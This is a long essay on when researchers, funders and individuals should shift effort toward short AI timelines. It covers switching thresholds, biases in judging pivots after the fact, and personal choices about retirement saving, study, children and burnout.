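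| No other global catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and can trade with those who disagree | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The future is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Work to prevent takeover therefore has more leverage in the 2027 case only if it reduces the risk by at least 29% more than it would in the 2035 case, or 54% more on MacAskill's figures. For example, if the work would lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, it would need to lower it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

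Both also rate 2035 well above 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by then. Taylor's published value for 2045 seems slightly too low, since her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Correcting it would reduce 2035's advantage from 1.93 times to about 1.75 times but wouldn't change the order.

MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in these numbers. They describe some of them as "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They started out expecting later dates to be best. They do stand by the claim that people should consider how good the future would be if they prevented a takeover, as well as how much they could reduce the risk of one.

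That point is sound, but the numbers don't justify leaning far either way, because differences in how likely each date is could easily outweigh them. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the 2027 risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the 2035 risk.

### Why researchers and funders get different answers

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, the field will have too few people who understand the problem and no time to train more. Each of those people could plausibly reduce the risk by the extra 30–50% required.

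A funder will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well if there is no time to start organisations or train staff. On timelines closer to 2035, she can increase her grants gradually and is more likely to be able to pay AI workers for an extended period. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on those timelines. For people trying to improve a future without AI takeover, they tentatively suggest focusing on 2045, because that work is wasted if takeover happens and they think takeover is less likely on longer timelines.

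In the 100-unit model, a funder loses little by switching late if her extra money could have achieved little by 2027. If her late loss were 20 units instead of 60, with the early loss still 40, her threshold for switching would be 67%. A researcher and a funder can therefore agree on the probability of short timelines and still be right to make different choices.

Delaney recommends a similar division. He thinks people in AI companies and important government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all share a forecast.

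A person's estimate of the overall danger can also affect the choice, but greater pessimism about AI is not always a reason to focus on short timelines. Delaney points out that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may believe most of the remaining danger comes from unusually short timelines, which is a reason to focus on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see hope only if timelines are long, and so focus on long ones.

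### Who is already leaning short?

In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging, by which he means giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and the wider public do too little of it. He compares an official who ignores short timelines to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

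But Ord suspects that people already working to make the arrival of AI go well may hedge too strongly against it coming early, and that some may have gone further and bet on an early arrival. He isn't sure, because nobody can easily see everything the community is working on. He hears many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, though this could partly be because urgent pleas attract attention. Delaney suggests that somebody should analyse how the field divides its effort between timelines.

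How the option-value argument applies depends on how many people have already switched. If most of the field has, one more researcher may add little to the short-timeline work and be badly needed in the long-timeline work. If governments have barely started to switch, an official who does so could still add a great deal. Ord wrote eight months before METR's report, though, and a higher probability of short timelines would justify moving more people than he had in mind.

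### Plans for both short and long timelines

In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, and warned that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He wants every plan to work both if 2027 is decisive and if the wait is longer.

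Mowshowitz's first condition is hard to meet. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, so he thinks people need more time. A campaign for a slowdown could satisfy him if it can succeed quickly and has a next step ready for 2028, but one that tells everyone 2027 is the last chance would fail his second condition.

One reader of Delaney's essay suggested listing possible projects in the rows of a grid and timelines in the columns, then rating each project as high, medium or low for every timeline. A project that rates high throughout would be a strong choice for someone very uncertain about timelines.

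There may be few projects that rate high whether timelines are short or long, and a plan that works in both cases may be the best choice in neither. In the 100-unit model without recovery, switching achieves 100 units if timelines are short and 60 if they are long, while staying achieves 40 and 100. A compromise that achieves 75 units either way avoids the worst results. But whatever the probability of short timelines, either switching or staying has a better expected result than the compromise. The difference is smallest at the 40% threshold, where switching and staying both average 76 units.

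A better compromise might be for the director to switch most of her team but leave two researchers to continue the old programme. Suppose she loses 5 units by doing this if timelines are short, and halves her loss from switching too early if they are long.

| Plan | Units if timelines are short | Units if timelines are long | Best when the probability of short timelines is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 40 | 100 | Below 27% |
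| Switch, but leave two researchers behind | 95 | 80 | 27–80% |
| Switch everyone | 100 | 60 | Above 80% |

The director's 20% is still too low to justify switching. But keeping two researchers on the programme instead of closing it lowers her threshold from 40% to 27%, so she could switch on weaker evidence. Two researchers can preserve a programme's records, skills and unanswered questions, but they couldn't sustain a movement that needs hundreds of people to keep recruiting.

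## Judging a pivot after the outcome is known

Suppose the director moves most of her team to short-timeline work in 2027, and transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2035. Her colleagues will be tempted to say she panicked. If it arrives in 2029, they may praise her foresight, although she made the same decision on the same evidence. These verdicts influence whom funders and officials trust next time.

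A decision to switch is sound if it follows from a reasonable reading of the evidence and costs at the time. Luck also affects how it turns out. In these four invented cases, everyone's switching threshold is 25%:

| | Timelines turn out short | Timelines turn out long |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision to switch** | A funder compares several forecasts, puts 30% on short timelines and pays for safeguards that are nearly ready. Companies are using them when transformative AI arrives in 2029. | A researcher reaches 30% just as carefully and leaves a six-year project. Transformative AI arrives in 2044, and nobody has finished the project. |
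| **Unsound decision to switch** | An analyst puts only 5% on short timelines but switches because her friends have. Her bill passes a year before transformative AI arrives in 2029. | A professor closes his laboratory after reading one alarming post. Transformative AI arrives in 2044, and his field is short of researchers. |

Anyone who switches when they see a 30% chance that it is time to switch should expect to be wrong seven times in ten. Switching is still right, because 30% is above the 25% threshold that applies when switching too late is three times as bad as switching too early. But an observer who looks only at results will usually call it a mistake, and a funder who rewards people for being proved right will mostly reward those who stayed.

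### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something ended, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes the original experiments on this hindsight bias. Students read a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some, the passage ended by reporting one of the four as the true result. Students who saw no result put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%.

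Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Asking students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome reduced the increase only to 9.2 points. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British won thought it mattered a great deal that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas won thought it mattered much less.

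Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one failure, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. The other study also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may share data.

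The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

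A modest hindsight bias can reverse a verdict when the probability was close to the threshold for switching. Suppose switching is right when the chance of short timelines is above 25%. One researcher puts the chance at 20% and stays, while another puts it at 30% and switches, so both are right. If timelines turn out short and hindsight raises observers' estimates by 10.8 points, they will think the first researcher should have seen a chance of about 31% and switched. If timelines turn out long, a downward shift of the same size will make them think the second should have seen a chance of about 19% and stayed.

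Hindsight bias therefore makes whichever choice turned out badly look worse, whether that was switching or staying. Nobody has tested whether judgements about AI timelines shift as much in hindsight as judgements about a war in Nepal. Psychologists have long suspected that hindsight bias makes people overconfident in their next decision, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier experiment that had shown this.

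### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, but their ratings still showed the bias.

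Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online and found a larger effect. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Each person saw only one version, whereas many of the original students had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Most of the online participants thought the outcome should count, but the few who disagreed were also biased by it.

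It is sometimes reasonable to consider the result when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that when an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that she ignored a warning. An outsider who knows only that a charity closed its training programme in 2027 can reasonably think a little worse of the decision if timelines turn out long. But if he has read the charity's forecasts and cost estimates, he learns nothing more from the result about how well it decided.

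### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from doing nothing. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Many people refused the vaccine even when it was clearly safer. On average, they would accept it only if it killed no more than about 5 in 10,000.

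A year later Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron tested moral judgement with a story about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill. In one version, he recommends a salad dressing that he knows will make the opponent sick. In another, the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. About two-thirds of the students thought recommending the dressing was worse than saying nothing, although the player wanted the same result both times.

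*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that studies finding no bias had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions.

But inaction can look worse when something has already gone wrong. In 2002 Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people about two football coaches whose teams had just lost. One changed his players, the other didn't, and both teams lost again. People thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret. When the previous match had gone well, they expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. The experiment measured regret, which isn't quite the same as blame.

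Courts have also punished people for not warning the public. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) describes how an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison after an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila in 2009. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. Prosecutors also accused the group of reassuring residents, so the case isn't purely about inaction.

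None of these experiments was about AI safety, so applying them to pivots is inference. Most people probably see switching as an action and carrying on as doing nothing. If so, they will blame a premature pivot more than a late one, and nobody would be alive to blame a late pivot that contributed to human extinction. A failed campaign also leaves speeches and predictions that critics can quote for years, while critics of a group that never campaigned can point only to a law that might have passed.

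Leaders who expect this blame may wait too long. Suppose a manager should switch once the probability of short timelines reaches 25%, but she expects people to blame her for a premature pivot as if it did 50% more harm than it really does. If she counts that extra blame as part of the harm, her threshold rises to 33%. At a probability of 30%, she will then stay when she should switch.

Within AI safety, people may instead feel pressure to switch. The field admires those who took advanced AI seriously before it was respectable, and after METR's report on Anthropic, continuing a ten-year project may look stranger than switching. The study of football coaches suggests that people will then find inaction harder to excuse. A government official may therefore fear blame for switching too early, while a researcher in the field fears being the last to switch. Someone could test this by asking both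 groups to judge the same pivot, described with different endings.

### When successful prevention looks like a false alarm

If people prepare for a disaster and prevent it, others see only that nothing happened and may conclude that the preparations were a waste. This is known as the preparedness paradox.

Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of being real, and preparations would stop a real one nine times in ten. Disaster then happens 3% of the time. When it doesn't, the chance that the danger was real is 27 in 97, or about 28%, so a quiet outcome should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the preparations were needed. If nobody had prepared, the same outcome would have shown that the danger wasn't real.

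The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the usual example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for years, and common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the whole thing had been a panic.

Some of the faults were real. In Sheffield, England, an unfixed date error led a hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But the economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious failures. That is good evidence against the most alarming predictions but weaker evidence against the repairs, because many of those countries depended less on computers and used software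 that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. Repairs to banks and power grids probably prevented serious trouble, but people could have waited to fix many less important systems until they failed.

AI policy could produce a more confusing case. Suppose a campaign wins a slowdown that delays transformative AI from 2030 to 2040. Observers in 2039 may call the campaign premature because transformative AI still hasn't arrived, although it would have arrived in 2030 without the campaign. Lifland and colleagues' forecast would help judge such a campaign because it gives the date they expect if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Campaigners could also misuse the paradox by taking credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. They would be more believable if they had said beforehand what evidence would show that a safeguard had worked, such as records of blocked attacks.

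Voters seem to give little credit for prevention. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential votes with federal disaster spending, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. If voters treat AI the same way, a president will gain more from leading the response to an AI disaster than from paying for the tests that would have prevented it.

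### Recording a decision before the outcome

A team leader can make her decision easier to judge fairly by writing a short record before she switches:

- the probability she puts on short timelines, and the event and date she means;
- her estimate of what each error would cost, and the threshold this implies;
- the best argument for staying;
- what would make her switch back, and when she will check.

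A researcher who changes direction without writing down a forecast may not remember what she believed. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't. The experts who advised on swine flu in 1976 didn't state their probabilities at their meeting, so later critics had to rely on what the experts said afterwards.

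A written probability can correct a false memory, but it won't remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students showed that bias even with the exact odds in front of them. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no weaker in studies that had tried to reduce it.

Recording the reasons for a pivot may help more. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which people showed less outcome bias if someone drew their attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they judged the decision. MIRI explained its reasons in its strategy updates, so outsiders can still judge how far each change depended on timelines. But people write such records partly to make themselves look good. Readers who know the outcome may also focus on the reasons that fit it, as the students in Fischhoff's study did with facts about the war.

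A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can't be biased by it. Hospitals can hide a patient's outcome from the doctors reviewing the case, but every reviewer in 2035 will know whether transformative AI has arrived. The team leader should therefore ask for an outside review within weeks of deciding, while nobody knows how the decision will turn out.

A trigger that a researcher sets in advance gives a reviewer something definite to check. It works only if it is precise, and the disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" shows how hard it is to write a precise one. New evidence can also make a trigger obsolete. If she promised to switch when a benchmark reached some score, then learns that the benchmark is faulty, she should break the promise and record why.

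Pivots are too rare to separate skill from luck by scoring people over many decisions. Suppose a researcher puts the probability of an outcome at 30%, her rival puts it at 10%, and she is right. On average, it would take about 20 independent pivots before the results favoured her estimate by 20 to 1, and nobody makes that many in a career. Combining the records of a hundred researchers who switched in 2027 wouldn't help much either, because they all bet on the same event and will all be wrong if timelines turn out long.

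She can instead make forecasts that someone can score within a year, such as whether a bill will get a vote or how well the next model will do on a particular test. If events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, her probabilities deserve some trust. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another, so a good record on bills and benchmarks would only weakly support her estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

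## Personal decisions made on a belief in short timelines

People who expect transformative AI soon may also change how they save, study and plan a family. Acting too early on these decisions is often worse than acting too late. Someone who stops saving for retirement and turns out to be wrong may be poor for decades, while someone who saves needlessly loses only some spending money.

### What people have done

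Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, hasn't paid into his 401(k), a tax-favoured American retirement account, for about ten years. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. In November 2026 Business Insider published the answers of six AI safety experts, including Soares, to questions about AI risk and their finances. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises them:

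| | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning it |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Continues |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Continues |
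| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without precautions | No change |

Two of the three people with the highest estimates of the danger still save money. This may depend more on when people expect the danger than on how likely they think it is, since Soares and Krueger expect it within ten years and the other two allow more time.

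Krueger has also decided not to have children and has turned down well-paid jobs in the AI industry, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. Briefly's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker* describes an AI researcher called Henry who avoids romantic relationships, gives much of his income to AI safety and builds cheap shelters. Another person wrote of spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their family lived in Boston, an arrangement they would probably not have chosen with 30-year timelines.

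These cases don't show how common such choices are, because journalists look for striking ones. In January 2026 a Business Insider newsletter asked readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. About 200 replied and 6% said they did, according to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*. The respondents were self-selected, and the question was about AI making everyone rich, not about extinction. Even a good survey would need to ask people why they weren't saving, because AI isn't the only possible reason. Fortune (2022) cites a study from before ChatGPT in which 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement until things "return to normal".

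### Three beliefs about AI and money

People who doubt the value of saving often merge three beliefs that have different consequences:

- **AI will transform the economy soon.** This is a reason to save more, because wages may disappear. Gleave saves more because he fears losing his income from work, and he has invested partly in companies that supply AI developers with chips and computing power.
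- **AI may kill everyone soon.** This is a reason to save less, but only in proportion to the chance that it happens before the money is needed.
- **Money will lose its use.** If so, nobody needs savings even if everyone survives.

Elon Musk holds the third belief. In January 2026 he said that AI would create so much abundance that retirement savings wouldn't matter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Olivia Mitchell, a pensions expert at the Wharton business school, objects that greater wealth doesn't guarantee everybody a share of it. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, also rejects Musk's advice, expecting AI to make Americans richer but not to suspend the basic laws of economics.

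*Rational retirement plans* combines the second and third beliefs. It argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years, and that savings will be wasted if it goes badly and will hardly matter if it goes well, because each dollar will buy so much. But superintelligence could also arrive without killing anyone and leave people without jobs but still paying rent. A saver might think there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives before she retires and that, if it does, there is a 25% chance of extinction and another 25% chance that money stops being useful. The chance that she won't need her savings is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, even though she thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before she retires.

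### How sure should someone be before she stops saving?

Suppose that, for the research director, stopping her pension contributions and later needing the money would be nine times as bad as saving money she never needs. The threshold formula then gives 9/(9 + 1), so she should stop only if she is more than 90% sure that she won't need the money. For her research programme, switching too late was the worse error, so the threshold was lower. Her 20% chance of short timelines may therefore justify changing her research, but it is far too low to justify stopping her pension contributions.

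If someone stops saving for retirement because they believe in short timelines, and they are wrong, the damage comes partly from lost growth. A 35-year-old who saves $6,000 a year until she is 67, and earns 5% a year after inflation, ends up with about $452,000. If she stops for the first ten years and then resumes, she ends up with about $231,000. To catch up, she would have to save nearly $12,000 a year from age 45. If she saves throughout those ten years and the world then ends, she has given up $60,000 of spending.

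The ratio of nine is only an example. Someone with a generous state pension or rich parents loses less if they stop saving, and someone who can barely pay for food and rent loses more by saving.

She can also save less without stopping entirely. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, Denkenberger (2025) proposes estimating the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. Ord's median date is 2038, so someone retiring that year would save half as much as usual.

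A simple economic model gives nearly the same answer. Let s be the share of income she saves, X the chance that she will need the money, and b the weight she gives to spending in retirement. If each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, she should choose s to maximise

**ln(1 − s) + X × b × ln(s)**

The best share of her income to save is s = Xb/(1 + Xb), where X is the probability that she will need the money. If b is 1/9, she saves 10% when she is certain to need it, 5.3% when X is 50% and 1.1% when X is 10%. The best share falls almost in proportion to X and is zero only when X is zero.

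Denkenberger's rule treats the arrival of transformative AI as the end of any need for savings. It would be safer to use the chance that the saver will be alive and need money, which is higher. This may also explain why Yampolskiy still saves. His 99.9% estimate covers a whole century and assumes that humanity doesn't change course, so his chance of needing a pension could be well above 0.1%. He says he would prefer not to be poor if humanity survives.

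After the warnings of September 2026, The Irish Times asked why anyone should pay into a pension if AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030. By Denkenberger's rule, a 10% chance of extinction justifies saving about 10% less. The article ends with the point that humanity has an almost 90% chance of surviving until 2030.

Retirement accounts have benefits that don't depend on reaching old age. A reader of *No one in my org puts money in their pension* noted that American means tests generally ignore such accounts, and that a 401(k) is safe from creditors after a lost lawsuit. But early withdrawals often carry a penalty. Marketplace reported in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, kept his money out of a 401(k) so that he could reach it in a disaster. He kept his savings elsewhere,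 which is much less risky than having none.

### Leaving university

Joshua Clymer took a gap year from Columbia University in 2022 and spent part of it at the Center for AI Safety. He told Marketplace that he didn't expect to return. He wanted to help prevent a catastrophe, and he thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that Alice Blair left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was afraid she might not live to graduate.

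Fear of dying before graduation isn't enough to justify dropping out, because a student who leaves in 2027 still dies if AI kills everyone in 2029. Her reason for leaving has to be what she would do with those two years, whether that is useful work or a life she prefers to studying. Clymer's case for leaving was stronger because he had somewhere to go.

Suppose a student with two years left would lose 2 units by staying if timelines are short, and 6 units by leaving for good if they are long. She should leave only if she thinks short timelines are more than 75% likely. If she could return later and recover two-thirds of the 6 units, her threshold would fall to 50%. But students who plan to return don't always do so. If she has an even chance of going back, the threshold is 67%. She can improve her chance of returning by asking for a formal leave of absence, with a written right to return,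 instead of withdrawing.

A degree might also become more valuable as AI improves. In the discussion of *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, one person advised almost everyone who wants an influential career against dropping out unless they have an excellent alternative. If AI lets every applicant do well on a work test, employers may rely more on degrees to tell applicants apart, though this is a guess.

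Parents can make the same bet for their children. In 2023 the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon weren't saving for their children's college education, and spent some of the money they could have saved on an expensive holiday. If they are wrong, much of the cost will fall on the children, who had no say in the decision.

### Children and family life

When Steven Adler left OpenAI, he wrote that thinking about where to raise a future family made him wonder whether humanity would last that long, as Fortune (2025) reported. The threshold formula helps less here, because it needs both errors measured on one scale. Someone who wants children but decides against them because of short timelines may regret it for life if the timelines turn out to be long. If timelines are short, someone who does have a child may have a few happy years with a child who never grows up. Forecasting can't settle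 whether that is worse than never having had the child, because that is a moral question.

People who never wanted children lose nothing by not having them, so Krueger's choice may be right for him but wrong for someone who shares his forecast and wants children. Postponing carries a risk of ending up childless, and waiting three years for better evidence is much riskier at 40 than at 30. The same forecast could also persuade a couple to have a child sooner, to get more years as a family.

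A move to another city is easier to reverse. The person working in San Francisco could return to Boston within weeks, but wouldn't get back the missed years of a child's life.

### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

People who make sacrifices like these need a way to tell when they have been wrong for too long. A longtime member of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposed one in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025). He suggested that the community pause in January 2028 and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation still felt basically as it did in mid-2025. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a level chosen in advance.

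Valentine suspected that the community's alarm works like a Shepard tone, an audio illusion that seems to rise forever but loops. Each time a predicted date passes, people say timelines were slightly longer than they thought and advanced AI is now just around the corner. He suggested that some of them may be projecting distress from early childhood onto a real problem, though he wasn't sure.

He was also worried about fear as a motive. In his view the community had spent two decades frightening people into donating, recruiting others or doing research. He thought this made sense in an emergency like a house fire, where everyone must act at once, but that when a danger unfolds over decades, it leaves people exhausted and still in danger. He thought fear had also led some people to deceive others and to treat outsiders with contempt. He wanted the community to work toward a future it hoped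 for as well as to avoid one it feared.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, objected that 2028 was a poor date for the test. He said most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a normal 2028 would be consistent with roughly 80% of the forecasts people had made. Valentine said he hadn't known this and conceded the point.

The arithmetic supports Habryka. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave a 20% chance of transformative AI before 2028, 50% from 2028 through 2032, and 30% later. If it hasn't arrived by January 2028, the probability she gives to its arriving by the end of 2032 should fall only from 70% to about 63%, which gives her little reason to relax.

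Other readers pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but not about how dangerous it will be. One disagreed with Valentine's order and thought most people should rest now and work harder as the end approaches. Another asked in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028* why anyone should wait, since people can be calmer today without doing less. That seems the best of the objections, because it accepts Valentine's concern about fear and doesn't depend on a forecast.

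Valentine replied that he wanted a test of motives more than of dates. He asked what people would see in 2028 if distress, rather than evidence, were driving the talk of doom. One reader suggested checking whether people spend more time on emotionally gripping subjects, such as timelines, than their usefulness justifies. The reader guessed, based only on his impressions, that most people in the field do. Even if fear explains why someone talks about a forecast, the forecast may still be right.

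By late 2026 the situation no longer felt the way it did in mid-2025, so the community will probably never meet Valentine's condition as he wrote it. But he had expected the alarm to keep growing whether or not it was justified. The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses in training are better evidence than the community's mood, because people can check them.

### Anxiety, long hours and burnout

One contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* sought counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years within months. They compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis, but more isolating because few people shared it. Antidepressants helped. They still save for retirement but spend more freely, see friends more often and have moved into AI work. In the essay *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, the writer says they can bear to live with short timelines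 in mind for minutes or hours at most before their mind returns to its ordinary sense of time.

Longer timelines can bring relief. Kokotajlo told Valentine in 2025 that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen after four years in which they hadn't. They have since shortened again.

These people chose to describe their feelings in public, so their accounts don't show how common such distress is. Timelines may not have caused all of it, since anxious people may be more drawn to alarming forecasts. Fear can also affect decisions. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to those who promise safety.

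Valentine's readers disagreed about how hard people can work. One worked 50 to 70 hours a week, with two to four weeks' holiday a year, and said he would do much the same if his timelines were 15 years longer. Another, who had burned out, warned that output drops quickly after 40 hours a week and that the harm from long weeks shows only after about three months. A third had worked long hours for far more than three months without trouble and asked for better evidence. Others thought burnout comes more from effort that seems to achieve nothing than from long hours. If so, someone who thinks disaster is near and unavoidable may be at particular risk.

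Suppose a researcher could produce 30% more by working 70 hours a week, but would burn out after two years and need a year off. If transformative AI arrives in two years, she produces 2.6 years' worth of normal work instead of 2. If it arrives in six, she goes through the cycle twice and produces 5.2 instead of 6. Working longer hours gains 0.6 years of work in the first case and loses 0.8 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if she thinks the two-year timeline has more than a 57% chance of being right. If she never fully recovers from the first burnout, the threshold is higher.
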